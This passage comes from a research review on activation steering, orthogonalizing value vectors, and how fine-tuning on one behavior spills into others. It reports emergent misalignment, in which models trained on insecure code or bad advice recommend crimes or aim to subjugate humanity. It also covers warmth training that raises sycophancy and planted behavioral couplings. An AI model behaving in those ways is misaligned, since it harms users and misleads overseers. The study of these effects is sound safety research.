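A different direction works much better. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, kept the same subtraction but used training to find the direction to subtract. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that the steered model would refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. Training also required the corrected vector to have almost the same effect on the intended behavior as the original, without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

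The vectors tested were for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across these behaviors and seven kinds of test, and the share of the intended effect that remained after removing the learned direction.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
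|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 113 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid nearly half the increase in Qwen2.5 14B but helped only modestly in the other two models, as in the earlier study. Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to their unsteered rates or below them. This improvement also held for three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in training.

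This is strong evidence that geometry matters. A single direction accounted for most of the harm and little of the intended effect, so most of the harm could be avoided while still changing these behaviors. Removing more directions did not help much. In one test on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions lowered harmful answers slightly further but more than halved the intended effect.

The constraints were also essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both in a test on Llama, harmful answers fell a little further, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. Many steering directions can make a model safer, but most would probably damage something else.

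The method may not simply remove a harmful component. In Qwen2.5 7B, both adding and subtracting the corrected vectors made the model safer than it was without steering. A purely linear effect would reverse with the sign, so some of the benefit must come from the model's nonlinear response.

The directions learned for different behaviors had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84, so they were related but not the same. When the researchers averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, steering with that vector raised harmful answers by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Part of the correction therefore transfers to a new behavior, but a full correction seems to need training on that behavior.

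An engineer could not have found these directions by measuring angles between known vectors. Li and Kasneci needed about 1,800 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones and the steered model's own responses to find them. They checked only refusal and the intended behavior, so the corrected vectors could still affect honesty or other behaviors they didn't measure.

### A warning but not a clearance

A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction does not always predict its side effects. For 26 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues compared each steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its measured effect on refusal. Three versions of the calculation gave correlations of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05, far weaker than those Li and colleagues found.

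The difference may come from the prompts. Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests, where a little steering can change whether the model refuses. Only one of the six prompt sets in the other study was about safety, and it mixed borderline requests with harmless ones. In the other five, which included coding questions and creative writing, the model would rarely have reason to refuse. The two studies also used different models and behaviors, so the conflict remains unresolved. A cosine that predicts refusal well on harmful requests may not predict it well in general.

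The evidence supports treating a large overlap as a warning. If the engineer's honesty vector had a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction, the results from Li and colleagues would be a good reason to expect more harmful answers and to correct the vector before using it. A cosine near zero removes that reason for concern. But the vectors that Li and colleagues made exactly orthogonal to refusal kept at least three quarters of their effect on safety, so the engineer with an 89-degree angle needs the harmlessness tests as much as before.

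## Whether orthogonalizing steering vectors removes the side effects

Most of a steering vector's effect on safety remained after the refusal direction was subtracted from it. Other researchers have tried to separate whole sets of steering vectors from one another. Their results range from a clear improvement to no change in behavior.

### Changing the vectors or changing the amounts

If two unit-length steering directions, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding d₁ to an activation also moves it by 0.7 along d₂.

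Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization deals with this by changing the vectors. It keeps d₁, removes the part of d₂ that lies along d₁, and rescales what is left to length one:

d₂′ = (d₂ − 0.7d₁) / √(1 − 0.7²)

With more vectors, each one loses its components along all the earlier ones. The order matters because d₁ is unchanged, so adding it still moves the activation by 0.7 along the original d₂. A variant called symmetric orthonormalization does not depend on order because it changes all the vectors together, each as little as possible.

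The alternative is to keep the vectors and change how much of each to add. Let the columns of D be the directions, let w list the requested change for each value, and let α list the amounts added. The activation then moves by Dα, and its movement along the directions is

DᵀDα = Gα

where G = DᵀD is the Gram matrix. Ordinary steering sets α = w, so the movement is Gw, which mixes the requests together. Setting α = G⁻¹w instead gives

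DᵀDG⁻¹w = GG⁻¹w = w

so the activation moves by exactly the requested amount along every direction. To move one unit along d₁ and not at all along d₂, the request is w = (1, 0), and the amounts are

α = G⁻¹w = (1, −0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = (1.96, −1.37)

The movement along d₁ is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and along d₂ it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. The table compares the methods when someone steers toward the first value only.

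| Method | Length of the vector added | Movement along original d₁ | Movement along original d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gram–Schmidt, starting from d₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gram–Schmidt, starting from d₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Symmetric orthonormalization | 1 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Inverse Gram matrix | 1.40 | 1 | 0 |

Orthogonal vectors can still move the activation along the original directions they replaced. Using the inverse Gram matrix prevents this but makes the steering vector longer. When a request names a single value, this method steers along the part of that value's vector that is orthogonal to all the other values' vectors.

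G is invertible whenever the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Controlling the coordinates separately therefore doesn't require orthogonal directions, and directions 30 degrees apart would be enough.

Ogasawara and colleagues use the same fact differently. They write the part of the activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as a sum of multiples of those vectors, and use the multiples as coordinates. Adding d₁ then changes only the first coordinate, even though d₁ and d₂ are not orthogonal.

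To leave the second value unchanged, the inverse Gram matrix holds the projection onto d₂ fixed, while Ogasawara's coordinates hold the coefficient of d₂ fixed. Either could match the model, depending on its readout gradients. In the toy model whose steering directions were 45 degrees apart, the original vectors already controlled the two values separately, whereas with the inverse Gram matrix, raising harmlessness would have lowered honesty.

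### Four climate values

Pan and colleagues ran the largest test of the inverse-Gram correction, using questions about climate change. Their four values were accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. Another language model judged whether the steered or unsteered answer showed more of the intended value. The target effect is the share of comparisons in which it picked the steered answer, with ties counting as half. They define the net steering effect as the target effect minus the average spillover onto the other three values.

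The table gives the results for difference-in-means vectors as percentages, measured on 200 questions for Llama 3.2 3B, 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Target effect: uncorrected | Target effect: corrected | Spillover: uncorrected | Spillover: corrected | Net effect: uncorrected | Net effect: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.2 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
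| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 |

The net effect rose in all three models, and the rise was statistically significant in the smallest one (p < 0.001). It also rose for vectors built in two other ways. So the geometry of the vectors affects how specific steering is.

But the correction lowered spillover only in the smallest model. In the other two, the gain came from a stronger effect on the target value. And since 50 per cent means no spillover, the average moved further from independence when it fell from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent. The corrected answers emphasized the other values less than the unsteered answers did, probably because the correction subtracts those values' vectors. That may suit someone who wants a contrast between values, but the engineer wants harmlessness to stay unchanged.

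Some of the gain may also come from a larger dose. Pan and colleagues change only the amounts α, so the corrected vector is longer at the same nominal strength, about 2.2 times as long for social justice, judging by their Gram matrix. In a sweep over 20 questions, the uncorrected vectors reached a net effect of 11.7 at strength 45, slightly more than the 10.4 that the corrected vectors reached at the standard strength of 26. But dose cannot explain the change in spillover, because spillover from the uncorrected vectors stayed between 62 and 65 per cent at all five strengths, while spillover from the corrected vectors fell from 65 to 47 per cent as the strength rose.

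Among steering vectors for Llama 3.2 3B that had not been orthogonalized, nearly orthogonal ones were no more specific than heavily overlapping ones. The probe directions had cosines of at most 0.21 with one another and a net effect of 5.8, while the difference-in-means directions had cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 and a net effect of 5.9. A failure to steer can't explain the similarity, because both kinds raised the intended value about equally often.

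### One value at a time

The average for Llama 3.2 3B hides large differences between the values. These figures count each of the judge's votes separately, while those above use the majority of three votes, so the two sets differ slightly.

| Intended value | Target effect: uncorrected | Target effect: corrected | Spillover: uncorrected | Spillover: corrected | Net effect: uncorrected | Net effect: corrected |
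|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.9 | 64.8 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| Technology and economics | 51.9 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 40.1 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Social justice | 52.7 | 59.4 | 47.1 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 21.7 |
| Future ethics | 55.0 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

For future ethics, the correction removed nearly all of the intended effect. Its vector had a cosine of 0.87 with the social justice vector, so separating the two removed much of the part that produced the effect. In Qwen, steering toward future ethics raised the other values more than future ethics itself, and the correction lowered the net effect from −7.9 to −11.2.

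The correction failed differently for vectors found by principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the differences between activations vary most. After correction, the net effect was between 11 and 14 points for three of the values but −5.4 for social justice. Pan and colleagues conclude that no correction can supply a signal that the original vector lacks. The social justice vector may also have pointed the wrong way, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Its cosines with the other three vectors were negative, whereas those in the 8B model were positive.

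Pan and colleagues also had people judge 240 of the comparisons. On the intended value, people chose the steered answer 33 per cent of the time with the correction and 15 per cent without it. On the other values, they chose it 14 per cent of the time with the correction and 12 per cent without it. These results support the claim that the correction strengthens the intended effect of steering, but not the claim that it reduces spillover. The published rates don't include how often people preferred the unsteered answer, so a fall in the other values might not show up in them.

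Instructing the model to emphasize a value worked at least as well as corrected steering. The net effect was 16.9 points, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). However, the effect of an instruction depended heavily on its wording, and three phrasings scored 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 on 50 questions. Combining the simplest instruction with corrected steering at half strength gave 27.7 and produced text about as fluent as that from corrected steering alone.

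### More values, and two values at once

With eight or ten climate values instead of four, uncorrected steering raised the untargeted values more than the intended one, for a net effect of about −3.5. Orthogonalizing the vectors raised the net effect to 9.0 with eight values and 6.7 with ten. In a separate test on medical ethics, it raised the net effect from 2.5 to 14.2, and most of the gain came from one value, reliance on evidence. The net effect for duties of care fell by 4.6 points, though that could be noise.

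The medical vectors probably still overlapped a good deal, although Pan and colleagues describe them as close to orthogonal and take the result as evidence that the correction helps even for nearly orthogonal vectors. They measure overlap by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is 1 for orthogonal vectors and was 5.3 here. Four vectors with pairwise cosines of about 0.5 would give the same ratio.

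The correction did worse when the requested values were closely related. For accuracy and social justice, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.54, it raised the net effect from −5.0 to 5.5, but for social justice and future ethics, with a cosine of 0.87, it lowered the net effect from 15.5 to 3.5. It also lowered the net effect for technology and future ethics, though by less. Both of these vectors overlap strongly with the social justice vector, for which the requested change was zero. To add half a unit along each while cancelling the movement along social justice, the correction has to subtract about 2.1 units of the social justice vector. Pan and colleagues propose a softened inverse, (G + βI)⁻¹, for such cases but have not tested its effect on behavior.

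They also tried to correct for the vectors' behavioral effects. In theory, the best amount of each vector to add depends on how much each vector changes each judged value, which is close to the table of cross-effects that defines behavioral independence. But small doses had almost no measurable effect, and the standard deviation between questions was nearly 12 times the average effect. After rescaling, the amounts were positive for all four values, so they would have raised all four together. The Gram matrix contains no information about behavior, which is partly why it is easier to use.

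### Orthogonal personality vectors

Experiments on personality traits have been less encouraging. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared three sets of traits in three families of models. Gram–Schmidt removed the overlap between the vectors and produced "negligible behavioral change". This is hardly surprising for two of the sets, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the Myers–Briggs types, because their vectors were already nearly orthogonal, with effective ranks of 97 to 99 per cent. Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the available dimensions and reaches 100 per cent when they are orthogonal. The third set, an informal collection of traits, had an effective rank of 85 per cent, so it is a better test.

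Steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits are not always orthogonal. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a cosine of 0.68 between openness and extraversion and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all five vectors strictly orthogonal made steering much weaker, so they separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5. They think some traits share a component that the model needs to respond coherently, and that removing it pushes activations outside their natural range.

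In a follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured the side effects of the original vectors and five adjusted versions in two models. They steered each trait up and then down, had a language model rate all five traits from 1 to 5 each time, and took the difference between the two ratings. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with symmetric orthonormalization.

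| Trait steered | Intended change: original | Intended change: orthogonal | Largest side effect: original | Largest side effect: orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
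| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The cosines between the orthogonal vectors were below 0.00000001, yet the vectors' largest side effects were nearly as big as the intended changes. Orthogonalizing shrank the largest side effect by an average of 7 per cent in Llama and about 15 per cent in the second model, Ministral 8B. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing geometric overlap does not guarantee behavioral independence.

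The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that orthogonal steering vectors must act independently, but a weaker test of whether overlap causes side effects. This is because symmetric orthonormalization leaves each new vector partly aligned with the other traits' original directions. In the two-vector example, orthonormalization reduced movement along d₂ from 0.7 to 0.38.

The ratings could also exaggerate the links between traits. Steering toward openness with the orthogonal vector raised extraversion by 3.0 points and agreeableness by 2.7, and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. A judge who finds an answer generally pleasant might rate it more favorably on every trait.

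With Gram–Schmidt, steering Llama toward conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and steering it toward extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the vectors were orthogonalized. But order alone can't reverse a vector, because what remains after subtracting the projections still points partly along the original. They computed Gram–Schmidt with a QR decomposition, which can return vectors with their signs flipped. They report that one vector kept −1.00 of its original signal, which is what a flipped sign would produce.

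Fluency also fell. Answers steered up on openness scored 5.0 out of 5 with the original vectors and about 4.4 with most of the adjusted versions, while answers steered down scored 3.8 and about 2.8. The original scores come from the earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may explain part of the drop.

### Setting a level instead of adding a vector

Ogasawara and colleagues combined their independent coordinates with a second change they call parameterized steering. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation. Parameterized steering moves each activation to a chosen level of the trait, so an activation already at that level doesn't move.

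They tested this on warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B. Steering against sycophancy and toward warmth at the same time lowered sycophancy from 85.0 to 51.5 per cent with both ordinary steering and the new method. Warmth fell from 61.5 to 30.0 per cent with ordinary steering but only to 43.0 with the new method, which recovered about two fifths of the loss. They note that their data contained almost no activations in the region for warm answers that are not sycophantic.

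To see where such gains come from, they measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. For ten combinations of traits with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, the average standard deviation was:

- 1.51 with ordinary steering
- 0.98 with parameterized steering along the original vectors, when they set the measured trait before the other one
- 0.36 with the same method, when they set the measured trait last
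- 0.83 with parameterized steering in independent coordinates, in either order

Most of the improvement came from setting levels. The independent coordinates made the result the same in either order, but they did not make the traits less sensitive to each other overall, since the average of 0.98 and 0.36 is 0.67.

In the same experiment, ordinary steering for one trait changed the score for another even when their vectors were nearly orthogonal. The wealth-seeking score varied by 0.78 as the strength of power-seeking changed, and the cosine between those two vectors was 0.73. The score still varied by 0.57 as the strength of a preference for short-term rewards changed, although the cosine between that vector and the wealth-seeking vector was only 0.03.

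In another test, they used traits closer to honesty and harmlessness, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward truthfulness and away from toxicity and social bias. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 63.0 to 84.0 per cent with parameterized steering, but only to 78.5 when they also used independent coordinates. Adding the coordinates also made the toxicity and bias results slightly worse, by 1 and 2.5 points.

### Rotating within a shared subspace

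*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) steers mainly by rotating activations rather than adding vectors to them. It finds an orthonormal basis for a subspace that contains the directions of all the requested traits. At each token, it measures which traits the activation opposes and sums their directions, giving more weight to those it opposes most. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along that sum, without changing that part's length or the rest of the activation. Usually it also adds a small push along the traits' own directions.

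The researchers compared ORBIT with vector addition and a trained classifier on three models, steering one to three traits at a time. A language model rated how strongly each requested trait showed, from 0 to 10, and ORBIT had the highest average rating in 16 of 18 settings. For pairs of traits such as empathy and sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the average was 1.8 without steering, 2.5 with vector addition and 4.0 with ORBIT.

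These gains don't show that ORBIT reduces spillover, because the researchers rated only the traits they were trying to change. ORBIT also doesn't make the traits orthogonal, because only the basis of the subspace is orthogonal and the target is still a sum of the original, overlapping directions. In one test of ORBIT meant to raise casualness and lower expertise, casualness rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and expertise fell from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

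Ghasemi and colleagues also found that the vectors for the same pair of conversational tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so measuring the angle at one layer may not reveal an overlap elsewhere. Pan's Gram matrices changed little between adjacent layers. The two results may still be compatible, because small changes could add up over many layers and the studies used different traits.

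### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, so the same results can count as a success by Pan's measure and a failure by Bhandari's. Pan's net effect rises if the intended value responds more strongly, even when spillover stays the same, as it did in two of the three models. Bhandari's figures for the personality traits show only the largest side effect, which can stay high even if all the others shrink.

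What the vectors share also depends on how researchers find them. Pan and colleagues found theirs by comparing persona prompts with neutral prompts. A single component, present almost equally in the vectors for all four values, accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in them. They interpret it as a general tendency to be opinionated. Removing it plausibly makes steering more specific, since it came from the contrast with neutral prompts and not from any one value. But in the personality vectors, the shared part seems to have included something the model needed to write well.

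Even the inverse Gram matrix guarantees only that certain projections stay the same. Pan and colleagues suggest that an engineer who steers one value could protect others by adding their directions to D and requesting zero change. With one protected direction, this amounts to subtracting the steering vector's component along it and lengthening the remainder. Li and colleagues tried the same subtraction with the refusal direction, and it did very little for safety. This fits Raj's finding that small cosines did not mean small side effects.

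The correction would barely change the engineer's pair of vectors. They are 89 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.017, so the inverse Gram matrix would subtract about 0.017 units of the harmlessness vector for each unit of honesty and turn the steering vector by one degree. If steering toward honesty changes harmlessness in that model, almost all of the change comes from something that orthogonalizing the two vectors cannot fix.

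## Side effects of fine-tuning on values that were not trained

Developers often change a model's values by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of the behavior they want. Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for prompts unrelated to the training examples. Training on one value can therefore change another, even if the directions representing them are orthogonal.

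### One update changes many behaviors

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. On a training prompt with input x₁, let g₁ be the readout gradient of the honesty score with respect to the layer's output. A small training step of size η that raises honesty changes the weights by

ΔW = η g₁x₁ᵀ

On a different prompt, the layer's input is x₂ and the readout gradient for harmlessness is g₂. To first order, the same step changes harmlessness by

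g₂ᵀ(ΔW)x₂ = η (g₁ᵀg₂)(x₁ᵀx₂)

The side effect depends on how similar the two readout gradients are and how similar the two inputs are. The angle between the steering directions does not appear in the formula. In an earlier example, the steering directions were at right angles, but the readout weights were (1, −0.5) for honesty and (0, 1) for harmlessness, which have a dot product of −0.5. If x₁ᵀx₂ = 2 and η = 0.1, a step that makes the model more honest lowers its harmlessness score by 0.1.

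A real training step sums such products over every weight matrix and every token in the examples, so many small overlaps can add up to a large side effect.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known side effect is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with security flaws in the answers. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had pre-registered. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course,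 the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to explain it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. For every subject, training GPT-4o on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct ones did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

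Fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version, so the cause cannot simply be that fine-tuning weakens safety training. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers, instead of showing it examples, also produced misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning varies widely with the training data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, using 168 questions from outside those areas. Between 27 and 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned. But *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent after training on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Another group had found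 a rate of 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data of any kind, while a rate near 30 per cent is harder to explain that way.

### How training can select a character

The formula for a training step allows side effects but does not explain why training a model on bad car advice should lead it to recommend bank robbery. To explain this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

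A simple calculation shows how this could link two values. Suppose a careful assistant has a probability of 95 per cent and a malicious one 5 per cent. The careful assistant writes insecure code for 1 per cent of ordinary requests, and the malicious one for 50 per cent. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious assistant is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

A malicious assistant would also give harmful advice about money or medicine, so the prediction changes for those subjects too. But if the user had asked for insecure code and both assistants would have complied equally often, the answer would not be evidence about the assistant's character, and the probability would stay at 5 per cent. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the analogy fits an experimental result that Marks and colleagues describe, in which the model does not become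 broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

Evidence from model activations also supports this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including one they call a "toxic persona". Adding this feature's direction to the original model made it misaligned, while subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories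 about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B the same answers twice, describing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations defined a small subspace that was similar across four subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

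But the model with the subspace removed also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the same character. If so, the experiment supports the character account but does not show how to keep the narrow behavior while preventing the broad one.

Other results fit the character account less well. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on Betley's two coding datasets, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The account predicts more misalignment from the insecure code. It also does not obviously explain why harmless but unusual preferences should cause misalignment. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account explains.

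Some of the side effect may come from shared weights, regardless of what character the training data suggest. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the gradient of a score for broadly misaligned answers. Their cosine was only 0.019 (an angle of 88.9 degrees), but that was more than 6,000 times the value for a random direction. The same comparison, made separately for each group of test prompts, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the score later moved on that group. However, a first step on ordinary chat had a slightly larger cosine, 0.023, and most of the comparison's predictive power came from how easily the score moved on each group after any training. The overlap helps predict where behavior will change, but it doesn't explain why insecure code in particular should make a model malicious.

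### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training on a desirable trait can have side effects too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested them on questions with verifiable answers.

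After models were fine-tuned to be warmer, their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average increase of 7.4 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', which means they had become more sycophantic. The gap was also wider, at 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness.

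Fine-tuning in general does not seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Adjusting for the warm models' shorter answers reduced their average increase only to 7.0 points, so length explained little of the difference. The warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth, but the comparison is good evidence that the style of the training data matters.

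The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. An engineer who tested only refusals and standard benchmarks would probably have missed the warm models' loss of accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues call the result a trade-off, but it is closer to spillover as defined here, because an answer can be both warm and accurate, as the rewritten responses were meant to be. They suggest that warmth and inaccuracy go together in human writing because people often soften the truth to be kind, or that the people who rated chatbot answers had rewarded warmth over correctness. Another possible reason, on the character account, is that a comforting friend is less likely to contradict someone. Instructing the original models to be warm had similar but weaker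 and less consistent effects, so the link between warmth and inaccuracy partly existed before the fine-tuning.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure directions in the activations, so we do not know whether warmth and accuracy were orthogonal in these models. Testing the engineer's inference would require controlling both the link between two behaviors and the angle between their directions.

### Joining two behaviors with documents

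Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Behavioral Couplings* by creating their own links between behaviors. They define a *behavioral coupling* as a relation in which training a model to show one behavior also brings out another. They invented three characters with two behaviors each.

| Character | First behavior | Second behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls to other animals | Prefers acacias to other trees |
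| Quanquer | Is most interested in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Aims to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a friendly rubber duck | Urges users to give up human friendships |

For each character, they generated 1,000 documents that described both behaviors, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with a similar amount of ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the combined text. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior. An owl example might ask for the model's favorite animal without mentioning trees.

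To measure the second behavior, they asked ten relevant questions ten times each and had another language model judge the answers. Training on the documents alone left both behaviors at or near zero, and fine-tuning alone produced only the first. But when fine-tuning followed training on the documents, the second behavior appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model (Qwen3.5 9B or gpt-oss-20B). For example, a model fine-tuned only to express interest in quantum mechanics began to state that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

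After the researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B on the first behavior, it showed the second in 49 to 93 per cent of answers. When they instead trained it on a similar behavior that the documents had not described, such as preferring cats or explaining science like Mickey Mouse, the second behavior appeared in at most 10 per cent. An engineer could therefore run several rounds of fine-tuning on other behaviors without discovering the link between these two.

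Couplings can also form chains. In another test, Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After they fine-tuned the model to explain science like a rubber duck, it recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers, even though no document connected whisky with rubber ducks. The rates for the other two characters were 71 and 100 per cent.

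The coupling did not always work in reverse. Training on the second behavior produced the first in 100 per cent of answers for Acaciawl and 97 per cent for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the examples discouraging friendship were written in an ordinary style and so may have trained the model not to talk like a duck. As with the asymmetric side effects of steering, nobody could have predicted this difference from the angle between two representations.

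### Steering at right angles to the second behavior

The documents might have worked by pulling the directions for the two behaviors closer together. To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on the documents and then steered it instead of fine-tuning it further. At each layer, they computed difference-in-means vectors v for the first behavior and u for the second. Steering along v brought out both behaviors. They then subtracted v's component along u, as Li and colleagues had done with the refusal direction, to get a vector v′ perpendicular to u. The table shows the highest rate of each behavior, in percent, across all 32 layers and every steering strength they tried.

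| Character | First behavior, steering along v or v′ | Second behavior, steering along v | Second behavior, steering along v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Quanquer | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Ducky | 100 | 70 | 60 |

In a model that had not trained on the documents, steering toward the first behavior never produced the second at any layer or strength.

This is close to a direct counterexample to the engineer's inference. The second behavior appeared even though the steering vector had no component along that behavior's direction. The geometry premise held by construction, at least for ordinary angles. The compatibility premise also held, because a model can like owls without liking acacias.

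One of the other three premises must therefore have failed. A later layer might detect Ducky from the rubber-duck style and then produce the rest of the character, which would violate isolation. Or the second behavior might depend on directions other than u, so that measurement or readout fails. Steering along u did produce the second behavior, so u can cause it, but other directions may cause it too. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

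The percentages are imprecise because each is based on ten answers, so the difference between 60 and 70 per cent is a single answer. Each is also the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, which biases the percentages upward. This selection cannot explain why the second behavior appeared at all, because the best result in the model without the documents was zero, but it could hide a weaker effect at most settings. The best layers and strengths changed after the correction, so overlap may still have contributed at some settings. Hahm and colleagues do not report the original angles between v and u, so the correction may have removed a large overlap or almost none.

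The characters are also artificial. The documents made up about half of the training text, and the generator that wrote them had instructions to present the two behaviors as an established pair. For Acaciawl, the instructions specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Links between honesty and harmlessness in ordinary text are likely to be weaker and less consistent. The experiment shows that training can couple behaviors in a way that orthogonal steering does not undo, but it does not measure how often this happens with real values.

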